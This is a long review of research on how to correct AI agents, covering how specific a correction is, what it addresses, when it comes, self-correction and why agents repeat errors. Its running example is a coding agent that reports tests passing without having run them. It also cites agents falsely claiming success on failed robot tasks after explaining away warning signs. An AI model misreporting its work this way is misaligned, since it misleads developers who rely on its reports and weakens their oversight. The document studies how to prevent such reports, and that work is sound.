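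Liu, Zhang and Choi had reached a less favorable conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected exchanges in which a user was dissatisfied with a chatbot's answer, and had a better model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the failed answer and the user's complaint. They then compared the two using a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human preference. In conversations from a site where people test chatbots, the replacement written with feedback scored higher 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not.

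The 19% is easy to explain, because a judge has no basis for preferring a vegan recipe if its input doesn't show that the user wanted one. The 48% is more serious, because the reward model's input included the complaint and the model still did not favor the answer that took it into account.

Liu and colleagues also trained two models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the replacement answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers written with feedback did better than models trained on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they did worse in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which could make it worse at following clear instructions.

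Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback was useful and the judging was at fault. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the large model's two revisions for each planted error, it chose the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Some of those choices could be reasonable, since a model that repairs the error unaided may also improve other things. So the researchers selected the 205 cases in which only the revision with feedback had repaired the error. The judge picked the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for the small model's revisions.

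The judge could spot the planted errors when the two answers were otherwise identical, choosing the correct original at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, though, and those made without feedback contained more changes to style, such as tone and formatting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these style changes distract the judge. They also argue that a model acting as a judge tends to miss the errors it can't repair alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on problems that Gemini had solved both with and without feedback, but 72.2% of the time on problems that Gemini had solved only with feedback.

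This is good evidence that a general comparison of two answers can miss a real repair. It does not fully settle the dispute, because the two teams used different baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise the faulty answer both with and without feedback. Liu and colleagues compared feedback with a clean start, in which the model never saw the faulty answer. Leaving a failed attempt in the model's context can itself do harm, as it did for the small code models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. A correction could therefore improve a revision without making it better than a fresh answer from a stronger model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a clean start with a revision after feedback, and check both for the specific fault.

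### The unrun tests

The command log provides that kind of check for the agent that reported a test run it never made, so nobody has to ask a model which report looks better. The results of the experiment on planted errors suggest how the developer's first three messages would probably compare, although the experiment did not involve agents using tools.

An agent told only "That is wrong" doesn't know which part of its work is wrong. It might suspect the date function, edit it again and make another unfounded report. A bare verdict helped with the planted errors, but each of those was the one known fault in a single text. After an hour of work across many files, an agent has far more places to look, so the verdict will probably help less.

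The correction "You reported that the tests pass, but you never ran them" removes uncertainty about what the agent did wrong. It also makes the repair obvious to any agent that can run the tests. Adding "Run the test suite now and correct your report to match the output" helps a capable agent little, though it does rule out merely deleting the claim. For a weak agent, the explicit instruction is an easy precaution.

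The date function is a different case if its tests fail because of the customer's date format, which isn't recorded in the project's files. If the developer says only "The function misreads dates," the agent knows the fault but has to guess at the repair. Adding "This customer writes the day first" gives the agent the fact it needs. The developer should at least name the fault, and should add the fix when the agent lacks the information or the ability to find it.

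### Specific to this task, or useful in the next one?

All the repair rates from the experiment on planted errors measure uptake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues never gave the models a later task, so they could not observe whether the most specific message also prevented the most repeated errors.

In people, the best correction for the current task is not always the best for later ones. In a 1994 experiment that Shute describes, students solving verbal analogies remembered more when they got the correct answers than when they got general advice, but they did no better on new problems. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two trials of feedback from language models with similar results. In the first, with 459 secondary school students, feedback improved the revision of an essay by 0.19 standard deviations compared with revising unaided. On a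 new essay, the difference was 0.13, which was not statistically significant but is too close to 0.19 to show that the benefit had disappeared. The second trial gives clearer evidence that the benefit can be lost. Programming students did better while they had the feedback, but they lost almost all the benefit when the researchers withdrew it.

To change an agent's later work, a correction has to be general enough to fit the next case as well as specific enough to act on. "Change line 40 so that it reads the day first" may be the quickest way to repair a date function, but it contains nothing the agent could use in another file, even if the message stays in its context. "This customer always writes the day first" is just as specific about the fault and applies to every later task for that customer. An experiment could test this by giving groups of agents corrections that differ only in how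 specific and how general they are, keeping each correction in the context, and counting how often the fault returns in new tasks.

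## Should a correction address the result, the method or the agent itself?

Two equally specific corrections can differ in level, meaning the thing they address. The developer with the unrun tests can object to the report, to the way the agent writes its reports, or to the agent itself. The usual list of levels comes from *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), and *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes Hattie and Timperley's model as still the dominant one in the field. Their model describes how pupils learn, so each level needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to agents.

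### Four levels and three questions

Like Kluger and DeNisi, Hattie and Timperley start from the gap between a learner's performance and a goal. To help close that gap, feedback has to answer three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? The developer could answer all three in one message: "I need a test result I can rely on when I merge. This report has no test run behind it. Run the suite and report its output."

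Each answer can be at any of four levels, and the correction reads quite differently at each.

| Level | What it is about | A correction for the unrun tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The result | "Your report says the tests pass, but you never ran them." |
| Process | The method | "You reported what you expected your edit to do. Take every test result from the output of a test command." |
| Self-regulation | The agent's own checking | "Before you send a report, compare each claim in it with your command log." |
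| Self | The agent as such | "You are a careless agent." |

The developer's first three messages (the bare verdict, the named fault and the fix) were at the task level, and the two standing rules were at the process level. The boundary between process and self-regulation is blurry. Hattie and Timperley place strategies for detecting errors at the process level, although checking one's own work is also the main part of self-regulation.

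### How good is the evidence for the ranking in people?

Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback about the self is the least effective, and that feedback about process and self-regulation is powerful for deep understanding. They think feedback about the task is powerful when learners can use it to improve their strategies or self-regulation, but that this happens too rarely. The benefits of task feedback often don't carry over to other tasks. In a 1998 study by Thompson, students improved on the questions they had received feedback on but did not apply it to other questions.

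The evidence is strongest for the lowest-ranked kind of feedback, which is about the person. Hattie and Timperley, using Kluger and DeNisi's data, report an average effect of 0.09 for feedback with praise and 0.34 for feedback without it. Feedback that strongly threatened self-esteem had an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.47 when the threat was small. Feedback designed to discourage lowered performance (−0.14). Wilkinson's separate 1981 meta-analysis of teachers' praise found an effect of only 0.12.

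These averages compare different studies, and the 0.09 is for praise about the task, so it is not purely a result about the self level. In a more direct test, a 1988 experiment by Ruth Butler, pupils who received only written comments learned more, but those who also received marks did not. The marks took no information away from the comments, so something about being graded seems to have stopped the comments from helping.

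The order of the other three levels is based mostly on theory. Hattie and Timperley cite individual studies in which process feedback led to deeper learning, but they don't give an average effect for each level. The large effect of high-information feedback in the 2020 meta-analysis doesn't establish the order either, because that feedback combined advice on self-regulation with more information.

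Another problem with classroom observation is that teachers choose the feedback level to suit the situation. Smit's *How to optimise the use of Hattie and Timperley's feedback levels* describes a study of 44 primary school teachers and 804 pupils in which task-level feedback predicted achievement in mathematical reasoning through pupils' interest in mathematics. It also cites a study of Australian football in which coaches gave more task feedback when their team was doing badly and more process and self-regulation feedback when it was winning. Process feedback would correlate with success in those matches even if it had contributed nothing.

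### Naming the symptom or the cause

For agents, researchers have tested the narrower question of whether naming the cause of a failure helps more than naming its symptom. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one task, the agent had to sort colored cubes into two boxes, one of which had a nearly invisible lid. The agents left cubes on top of the lid and never removed it in 36 attempts.

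To test feedback, Xie and colleagues took each model's failed first attempts at eight of the harder tasks. They gave new agents the record of a failure and one of four messages, then let them try once. The first message gave only the verdict. The second added the measured error, such as an object's distance from its target. The third also included the hidden cause, and the fourth added to all of this a repair that the researchers had already tested in the simulator.

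| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| ...and the measured error | 53% | 25% | 50% |
| ...and the hidden cause | 93% | 61% | 71% |
| ...and a tested repair | 83% | 58% | 86% |

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 improved by far the most when they were told the cause, while GPT-6 Astra improved just as much when it was told the measured error. Agents that didn't know the cause tended to change the wrong thing. When the two stronger models missed the cause, they blamed a slip of the arm in 51% of attempts and adjusted its speed, force or distance. Each percentage in the table comes from only 28 to 36 runs, but a rise from 16 successes in 30 to 28 in 30 is too large to dismiss as luck.

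It is harder to say whether this is evidence for the process level. Hattie and Timperley's definition of process feedback includes information about relations in the environment. "A cube released over that box stops on the lid" fits that definition, because it explains why the agent's method cannot work. But it also tells the agent a fact it had failed to discover, so the whole gain could come from the added information. To test level alone, a researcher would need to write messages that contain the same facts and differ only in whether they are about the result, the method or the agent's checking. No published experiment on agents seems to do this.

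With the repair added, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25 of 30 runs instead of 28, and Sonnet 5.5 in 21 of 36 instead of 22. Differences this small could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues offer another explanation based on the logs. Agents given a prescribed repair tended to follow it mechanically and didn't adjust when the arm ended up slightly out of place. That might be why the repair worked best for planted errors in text but not here, since correcting a sentence takes one step, while moving a lid takes several that the agent has to adapt as it goes.

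Once an agent knows where the error lies, further explanation may add little. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), five models retried 270 failed tasks. One message named the original error and its type, and a longer one also gave the evidence for the error and traced how it had spread. On failures that involved more than one kind of input, such as text and images, the longer message raised recovery from 32.8% to 35.3%. Four of the five models improved.

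A correction that reports only the symptom can make an agent's behavior worse. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to write a failed tool call again once the call and its error message were in their context. They reproduced the call exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in context, and little from the error message.

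Users mostly see the symptoms of an error rather than its cause. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error begins from the steps that pass it on and the step where the user notices it. For example, an agent may assume a wrong value early on, reuse it in several calculations, and reveal it only in its final recommendation. The method works backward from the user's complaint and uses a model to predict which hypothetical repairs would have prevented the problem. It located causes more accurately than earlier methods, but it does not rerun the agent with the repairs, so this does not yet show that better diagnosis helps agents recover.

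The developer with the unrun tests has the same difficulty, because they can see the false report but may not know the reason for it. If the test suite needs a database that isn't running, a rule to take results from test output will stop the false claim, but the tests still won't run. "The suite needs the database, so start that first" addresses the cause, but the developer can write it only after finding that cause.

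### Asking an agent to check its own work

Self-regulation feedback seems attractive because it could work even when the developer doesn't know what went wrong. The simplest version is to ask the model to review its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as a test result or a user's verdict.

Early results on self-correction were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models could not reliably judge whether their answers were right, so they often replaced right answers with wrong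 ones.

Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier papers had reported from similar methods depended on the answer key. The earlier experimenters had used the key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. In another case, the review prompt contained requirements that the original request had left out. When the original request included them, the score was 81.8, and reviewing the answer then lowered it to 75.1.

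Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an influential design and one of the methods that Huang and colleagues criticized. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. The program keeps up to three of these reflections and adds them to the context of the next attempt. The reflections concern later attempts at the same task, so the method is a way to improve uptake and does not show carryover to new tasks.

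In a text-based simulation of household chores, agents with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials, about 22 percentage points more than agents that retried without reflecting, so the reflections did add something. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that reflection scored 8 points higher than showing the model its last attempt. But between attempts, the agents in that test were told whether their answer matched the answer key. Reflexion is therefore good evidence that an agent can turn an outside verdict into useful advice for itself, but much weaker evidence that it can do without one.

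Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple formula for when unaided review pays off. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

If a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts with half its answers right gains 12.5 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points because it has more right answers to spoil. Zhang found that review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, covering 29 open-weight models. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on grade-school mathematics even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gained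 6.5 points on the same problems and spoiled only 4.2% of its right answers.

Self-correction works better when the model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on several kinds of task. One task was to assign true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula came out true. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%.

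Stav and colleagues suggest that their strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained less because it had less room to improve. That is plausible for the logic problems, where it rose from 97% to 100%, but not for the expert-level exam questions, where it rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% and still got about two-thirds wrong. On the exam questions, the review corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Tayal and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, that a model can't find a gap in its knowledge by consulting the same knowledge. Some of the gains might also have come from trying again, because Stav and colleagues compared each revision only with the first answer.

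Current agents still have trouble checking their work when the problem is easy to misread. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts on two of the robot tasks with subtle failures. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Opus 5.5 felt the arm stop too early, decided that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and later reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified" while some lay on the lid. Instructing Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success on these tasks from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause of the failure raised success to 88%.

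The wording of a self-checking rule may determine whether it helps. Xie and colleagues also wrote five rules for GPT-6.1-Sol and added them to its instructions before it began. The rules included testing an assumption with a small reversible movement before relying on it, looking again after letting go of an object, and changing a named choice after each failed attempt. Success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and the rate of false completion claims fell from 22% to 14%. First-attempt success rose less, from 47.5% to 52.5%. The researchers derived the rules from failures on these same tasks, so the gains might be smaller on other tasks. Still, the rules made the agent collect new evidence, which it might not do if asked only to "verify" its work.

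The false test report is well suited to self-checking because the command log contains the evidence. Telling the agent to "compare each claim with your command log" gives it an outside record, while asking "Are you sure?" prompts it to reread its own report, which it had already accepted.

### Praise, blame and pressure

The evidence on agents is least useful for corrections that address the agent itself. Published tests of polite, rude or urgent prompts mostly vary the wording of a first question, so they don't show what praise or blame adds to a correction. The closest result from self-correction research concerns pressure to change an answer. Zhang had 11 models reconsider the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions under five different instructions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a new answer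 added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

This resembles a frustrated user insisting that an answer is wrong, though the instructions varied in how strongly they urged a change, not in how rude they were. Many of the first answers were also right. A developer who has read the log knows that the report is wrong, so pressure to change it would do less harm. The risk is that the agent will also change other parts of the work unnecessarily, and even a mild request can cause unnecessary changes. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues in a word game, it changed about 99% of them, and its average score fell slightly.

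The main argument against giving people personal feedback is that it threatens their self-esteem and draws their attention to themselves. Hattie and Timperley describe pupils who dismiss criticism that conflicts with their view of themselves, and others who lower their goals to avoid failing again. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, older students even took praise after a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability. These reactions depend on a person caring about their reputation and remembering the remark. A coding agent has no peer group in which to protect a reputation, and it keeps the remark for its next session only if someone saves it.

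Other mechanisms could still make personal remarks harmful. "You are careless" gives an agent no more information about the fault than a bare verdict. If the remark goes into an instruction file, it describes the agent as careless in every later session, which might make the model slightly more likely to continue with careless work. Praise could cause a different problem. After "Great work, but you never ran the tests," an agent might treat the job as nearly finished, much as the children in the French classes could mistake a gentle correction for approval. These are guesses about how models work, not established effects.

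Butler's comparison of comments with and without marks suggests a way to test how remarks added to a correction affect an agent. Researchers could collect reports in which agents falsely claimed to have run tests, and reply to each with the same sentence naming the fault. Some agents would get only that sentence, while others would also get an insult, a compliment, a warning that the matter is urgent, or a neutral remark of the same length. Researchers could then check the command logs to count how many agents ran the tests, and compare the files to see what else the agents changed.

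## When should a correction be given?

A developer can correct an agent's plan before the work starts, interrupt the agent during the run, or wait for its final report. Teachers face a similar choice between correcting a pupil at once and returning marked work days later. Researchers have compared immediate and delayed feedback in people since at least the 1940s, and neither is better in general. The evidence on agents is much newer and favors early feedback, at least when later steps build on earlier ones.

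### Immediate and delayed feedback in people

Kulik and Kulik (1988) combined 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning. In classroom studies with real quizzes and teaching material, immediate feedback usually worked better than delayed feedback, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. In experiments where people learned the content of a test, delayed feedback usually worked better, by 0.36. Laboratory studies of memorizing lists gave mixed results.

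Delaying feedback could help people learn in two ways. They may forget their wrong answer while they wait, so it interferes less with learning the right one. Delayed feedback may also act as a second study session, and people remember material better when they spread their study out. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, tested both explanations by teaching undergraduates trivia. The students then took a test and saw each right answer either immediately after the question or at least several minutes later. On a final test in a second session, students were more likely to repeat their right answers if the feedback had come late, but delay made very little difference to how many errors they corrected. The benefit of delay in such experiments may therefore come mostly from helping people remember answers that were already right.

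Smith and Kimball also describe a count of 39 studies of feedback timing and long-term memory. Delayed feedback did significantly better in 16, immediate feedback did significantly better in 12, and 11 found no significant difference.

Timing seems to matter even less, on average, in ordinary college courses. *ManyClasses 1* (2021) compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback given a few days later, using a randomized experiment within each of 38 classes. The classes had more than 2,000 students, and the instructors came from 17 disciplines and 15 campuses, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). The estimated effect of timing on later assessments was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any difference that holds across classes is probably tiny. None of the 40 class and student characteristics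 the researchers checked clearly changed the result. There were hints that delay might help a little in certain kinds of class, but the study included few such classes.

Some narrower experiments do favor delay when people have to apply what they learned to something new. In *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* (2014), engineering students got feedback on their homework either right after the deadline or a week later. Those who waited did better on new exam problems on the same concepts, although students said immediate feedback helped them most. In a 1992 experiment by Schroth, which Shute describes, delays of up to 30 seconds slowed people's learning of a concept but helped them apply it a week later.

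Task difficulty may also matter, but the findings conflict. Shute cites a 1999 paper by Clariana for the view that difficult tasks call for immediate feedback and easy ones for delayed feedback. A year later, Clariana, Wagner and Roher Murphy found the reverse in a test on a series of lessons. Delay made almost no difference on easy questions (−0.06) but helped very much on difficult ones (1.17).

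### Does constant feedback make people depend on it?

Research on movement skills addresses a related question, how often learners should get feedback. Much of it tests the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984. On this view, feedback improves practice by guiding learners toward the right movement, but learners who get it after every attempt may come to rely on it. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, describes the hypothesis as predicting that feedback helps people when they use it to reduce error and harms them when they rely on it.

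In a 1989 experiment that Shute describes, Schmidt and colleagues had people practice a simple timed movement. Some learned their results after every attempt, and others after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. People who waited longer for their results did worse during practice but made fewer errors on a later test.

Researchers came to widely accept that the effect of feedback frequency depends on when people are tested, and began to favor tests about a day after practice. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled experiments that tested people right after practice or about a day later, and found no significant change in the effect between the two test times. A real change could still be too small for the analysis to detect.

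Immediate correction has a clearer advantage in work where one error leads to another. In a study that Shute summarizes, Corbett and Anderson compared versions of a tutoring program for students learning to code. The strictest version stopped students as soon as they made an error and had them fix it before going on. Another version only flagged errors, and a third gave feedback when students asked for it. Students with the strictest version finished the problems fastest and did as well on later tests as the others. This is probably the closest of these human studies to correcting a coding agent, since one early mistake can also make a program fail.

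### What delay means for a language model

Most reasons for delaying feedback to people do not apply to an agent in ordinary use. Spaced study strengthens a person's memory, but showing a model the same answer twice, an hour apart, does not change its weights. A delay also does not remove a failed attempt from the model's context, where it can lead the model to repeat the mistake. The guidance hypothesis is also hard to apply, because it is about what people learn from practice.

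The hours that pass between an error and its correction hardly matter for an agent. If an agent finishes a task on Monday and nobody touches the project or the conversation, a correction on Friday joins the same context as one on Monday would have, and should have the same effect. It is more useful to measure delay by the number of steps the agent has taken since the error, because each step often uses the result of the one before.

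A late correction can also fail to reach the agent's context. The developer may have started a new session, or the program may have shortened the conversation and dropped the details that the correction refers to. A comment left in a code-review tool has no effect on the agent's work if the agent never opens the tool. Even a message typed mid-run can influence the agent only after the surrounding program adds it to the context, usually between steps.

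### Feedback on the plan, during the work and after delivery

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback at different stages of the work of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The researchers shortened 100 detailed research requests, removing some of what the user wanted, and then let the agents ask questions. A language model playing the user answered with the help of a finished report that the agents could not see. The agents' scores depended largely on how closely their own reports matched the finished one.

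To study timing, Feng and colleagues had two models work on 30 of the tasks. The scores are averages of five measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

| When the agent could ask | Most exchanges allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 1 | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During the research | 3 | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing the report | 1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
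| At every stage | 5 | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Feedback at the planning stage helped both models more than feedback at any other single stage, even though planning allowed one exchange and research allowed three. Llama 4 Maverick gained 8.8 points from feedback on the plan alone and 9.7 from feedback at every stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.1 points from feedback on the plan alone and 4.7 from feedback at every stage, so later feedback also helped it considerably. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the half-point difference between planning and research feedback is small enough to be chance.

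Agents that received feedback at every stage scored highest overall, but they could have up to five exchanges. Their advantage could come from getting more feedback rather than from getting it at several points. An experiment with the same number of exchanges in every condition would help distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment also tested feedback milder than correction. The simulated user mostly told agents what to emphasize or cover, and could do so before they had done anything wrong. An agent's last chance to ask for this advice came before it wrote its report, so the results don't cover feedback given after the report was delivered.

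The best time for a correction may depend on what the agent doesn't know. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied missing information to agents at points from 10% to 90% of the way through long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10%. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three tries fell from 78% to the level they reached with no clarification. Information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Clarification of either kind after the midpoint left agents doing worse than with no clarification.

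A developer's wish for a program that rejects ambiguous dates instead of guessing at them is information about the goal, and it affects the whole design. The fact that a customer writes the day first is information about an input, and the agent may be able to add it later with a small change. It is less clear why late clarification did harm. An agent might start to rebuild its work with too few steps left to finish, or combine the new information with parts that still follow the old assumption.

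Despite these results, an error can still be worth correcting late. Don-Yehiya and colleagues corrected all their planted errors after delivery, and the models repaired most of them. But each answer was a single text, with no further work built on it. To compare the three moments directly, researchers would need to plant the same error in a long task, give the same correction to one group of agents at the plan, another in mid-run and a third after delivery, and count the repairs and the extra steps.

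### What a late correction costs

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to build a program that imports a customer's orders. At step 10 it wrongly assumes that the customer writes dates with the month first, and all its later work depends on that assumption. If the developer notices after step 12, the agent has to redo 3 steps (10 to 12), and the whole job takes 53. If the developer notices after step 50, the agent has to redo 41 steps (10 to 50), and the job takes 91.

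For an error at step *e* that someone notices after step *n*, the calculation is

steps to redo = *n* − *e* + 1

Some later steps may not depend on the error. If only a share *p* of them do, the agent has to redo about 1 + *p* × (*n* − *e*) steps. With a share of 25%, the agent redoes 11 steps instead of 41 if the error is noticed at step 50, and about 1.5 instead of 3 if it is noticed at step 12. The early correction then saves 9.5 steps, compared with 38 when every later step depends on the error.

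The developer has to weigh this saving against the cost of interrupting the agent, including when there is nothing to correct. Suppose one run in ten contains the date error. If the developer stops every run at step 12 and always spots the error, this saves 38 steps in each faulty run, or an average of 3.8 steps across all runs. The check is worth making only if it costs less than 3.8 steps of the agent's work, and a few minutes of a developer's attention will often cost more. Checking the plan once, before step 1, is easier to justify because it doesn't interrupt any work, although an assumption that the agent makes at step 10 may not appear in the plan.

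The calculation is different when a step can't be undone. If step 30 deletes customer accounts or sends out invoices, redoing it later doesn't repair the harm, so the developer should check before that step even if errors are rare.

Interruptions can also make the work worse. Across seven models and 100 tasks, Feng and colleagues found that letting agents ask questions raised the score in 74.4% of cases and lowered it in 19.9%. Some of the drops may be due to chance, because an agent's results vary from run to run, but an agent can also ask the wrong question or misuse the answer. Asking more often did not reliably produce larger gains. Grok 4.1 Fast improved by 8.0 points with about one exchange per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 6.4 points with more than three. Costs also rose in most cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated cost of a report rose from $0.99 to $2.22.

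In the case of the unrun tests, waiting for the report adds very little work. The agent makes the false claim in its last step, so if the developer corrects it right after delivery, the agent only has to run the tests, make any repairs they show are needed, and redo the report. An interruption at step 12 would have come too early to catch the claim. But if the developer merges the code before correcting the agent, other people may start to build on it, which adds to the work to redo.

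### Can people agree on when to step in?

Developers can't watch every step, but a program could watch the agent instead and interrupt it at the right moment. To build and test such a program, researchers need examples of right moments, and people may disagree about which moments those are.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators read the log of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug in astronomy software. Using the same written criteria, they marked the points where someone should have made the agent pause, reflect or clarify what was unclear. One annotator marked 8 actions, another 6 and the third 15. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.047, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally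 require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

This measure is strict, because it counts marks on actions 42 and 43 as a disagreement even though an interruption at either point might have the same effect. Two of the annotators agreed fairly well, and the third mostly marked different places. One log and three annotators are too few to establish how much developers in general would disagree. The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so it may not have needed an interruption at all.

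Modgil also tested automatic triggers. One kind estimated how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place, and called for an interruption when the estimate passed a threshold. Across five logs, these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, far too often to show when to interrupt. Modgil first attributed this to the agents, which seemed never to recover from difficulty, but a correction to the paper traced the problem to the software, which could not register recovery.

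Language models that judged each action did little better. A small model never marked an action for interruption. Larger models did, but matched at most one or two of the main annotator's marks for each type of interruption. Results also varied between tests with the same settings. One model marked 6 actions as points where the agent should reflect in the first test and 13 in the second.

If trained people disagree this much, a trigger's score against one person's marks is weak evidence of its quality. The trigger could score poorly and still do as well as another annotator would, or score well only because it reproduces that person's habits. A better test would be to restart an agent many times from the same point, interrupt half of the runs, and compare the success rates and step counts of the interrupted and uninterrupted runs.

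For some faults, nobody has to decide when to give the correction. For example, if a report claims that tests passed but the command log contains no test run, a program can hold back the report and return it to the agent with a message naming the fault. The agent then receives the correction one step after the error, before the developer has read the report or merged the code.

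## Why do agents repeat errors they have been told about?

An agent can be corrected one step after an error and still repeat it in the next attempt. Sometimes the model can't use good feedback to produce a right answer. In other cases, something already in its context, such as the failed attempt or an early wrong assumption, influences the next step more than the correction does. These causes need different remedies, and there is little evidence for most of the remedies.

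### Ten attempts with good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a good correction a model can use. A model answered a question, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again for up to ten rounds. Its context included all its earlier answers and the feedback on each. The questions came from nine sets with known answers, including AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions with four options each.

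With the weakest of the three kinds of feedback, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. With the middle kind, it saw the correct answer, plus a worked solution if there was one, and wrote its own feedback. With the strongest, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback from the same material. More informative feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

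The researchers instructed the feedback writer not to reveal the answer, and a program replaced any right answer it found in a message with "[masked]". In ordinary multiplication problems, the program also hid the partial products, because the model could have simply added them to get the answer.

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below their ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. The ceiling is the score a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback it received. Jiang and colleagues give no formula for it but explain that faulty feedback lowers it, so it seems to be the final score plus the share of problems the model missed despite good feedback. If a model solved 80 of 100 problems and had good feedback on 15 of the 20 it missed, its ceiling would be 95.

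To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the records of two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It attributed between 63% and 100% of the failures on each question set, including 100% on AIME, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model did not use clear, accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample.

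"Resistance" may be a misleading word for some of these failures, because it also covers a model that understands a correction but can't do the mathematics. When the task was to multiply numbers in base 16, no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds, which looks more like inability. In another of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Green Revolution, and gave the same answer after feedback hinted that another crop came first. Most histories start with wheat, so repeating the answer may have been reasonable.

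The GPQA shortfall is harder to explain by inability, because a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. If a question was still unsolved after ten rounds, the model must have repeated answers it had been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw this directly in the multiple-choice tests, where models often stayed with one or two options.

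### What didn't explain the resistance

The researchers then looked for causes. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it improved, and neither did its familiarity with the subject, which they estimated from page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. Resistance to feedback was not consistently higher on longer multiplication problems than on shorter ones. Different models also kept failing different questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models failed, only 7% were failed by all three.

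These checks make the simplest explanations less likely, but most of the checks are correlations in one family of models. They don't show what happens inside a model when it repeats a rejected answer.

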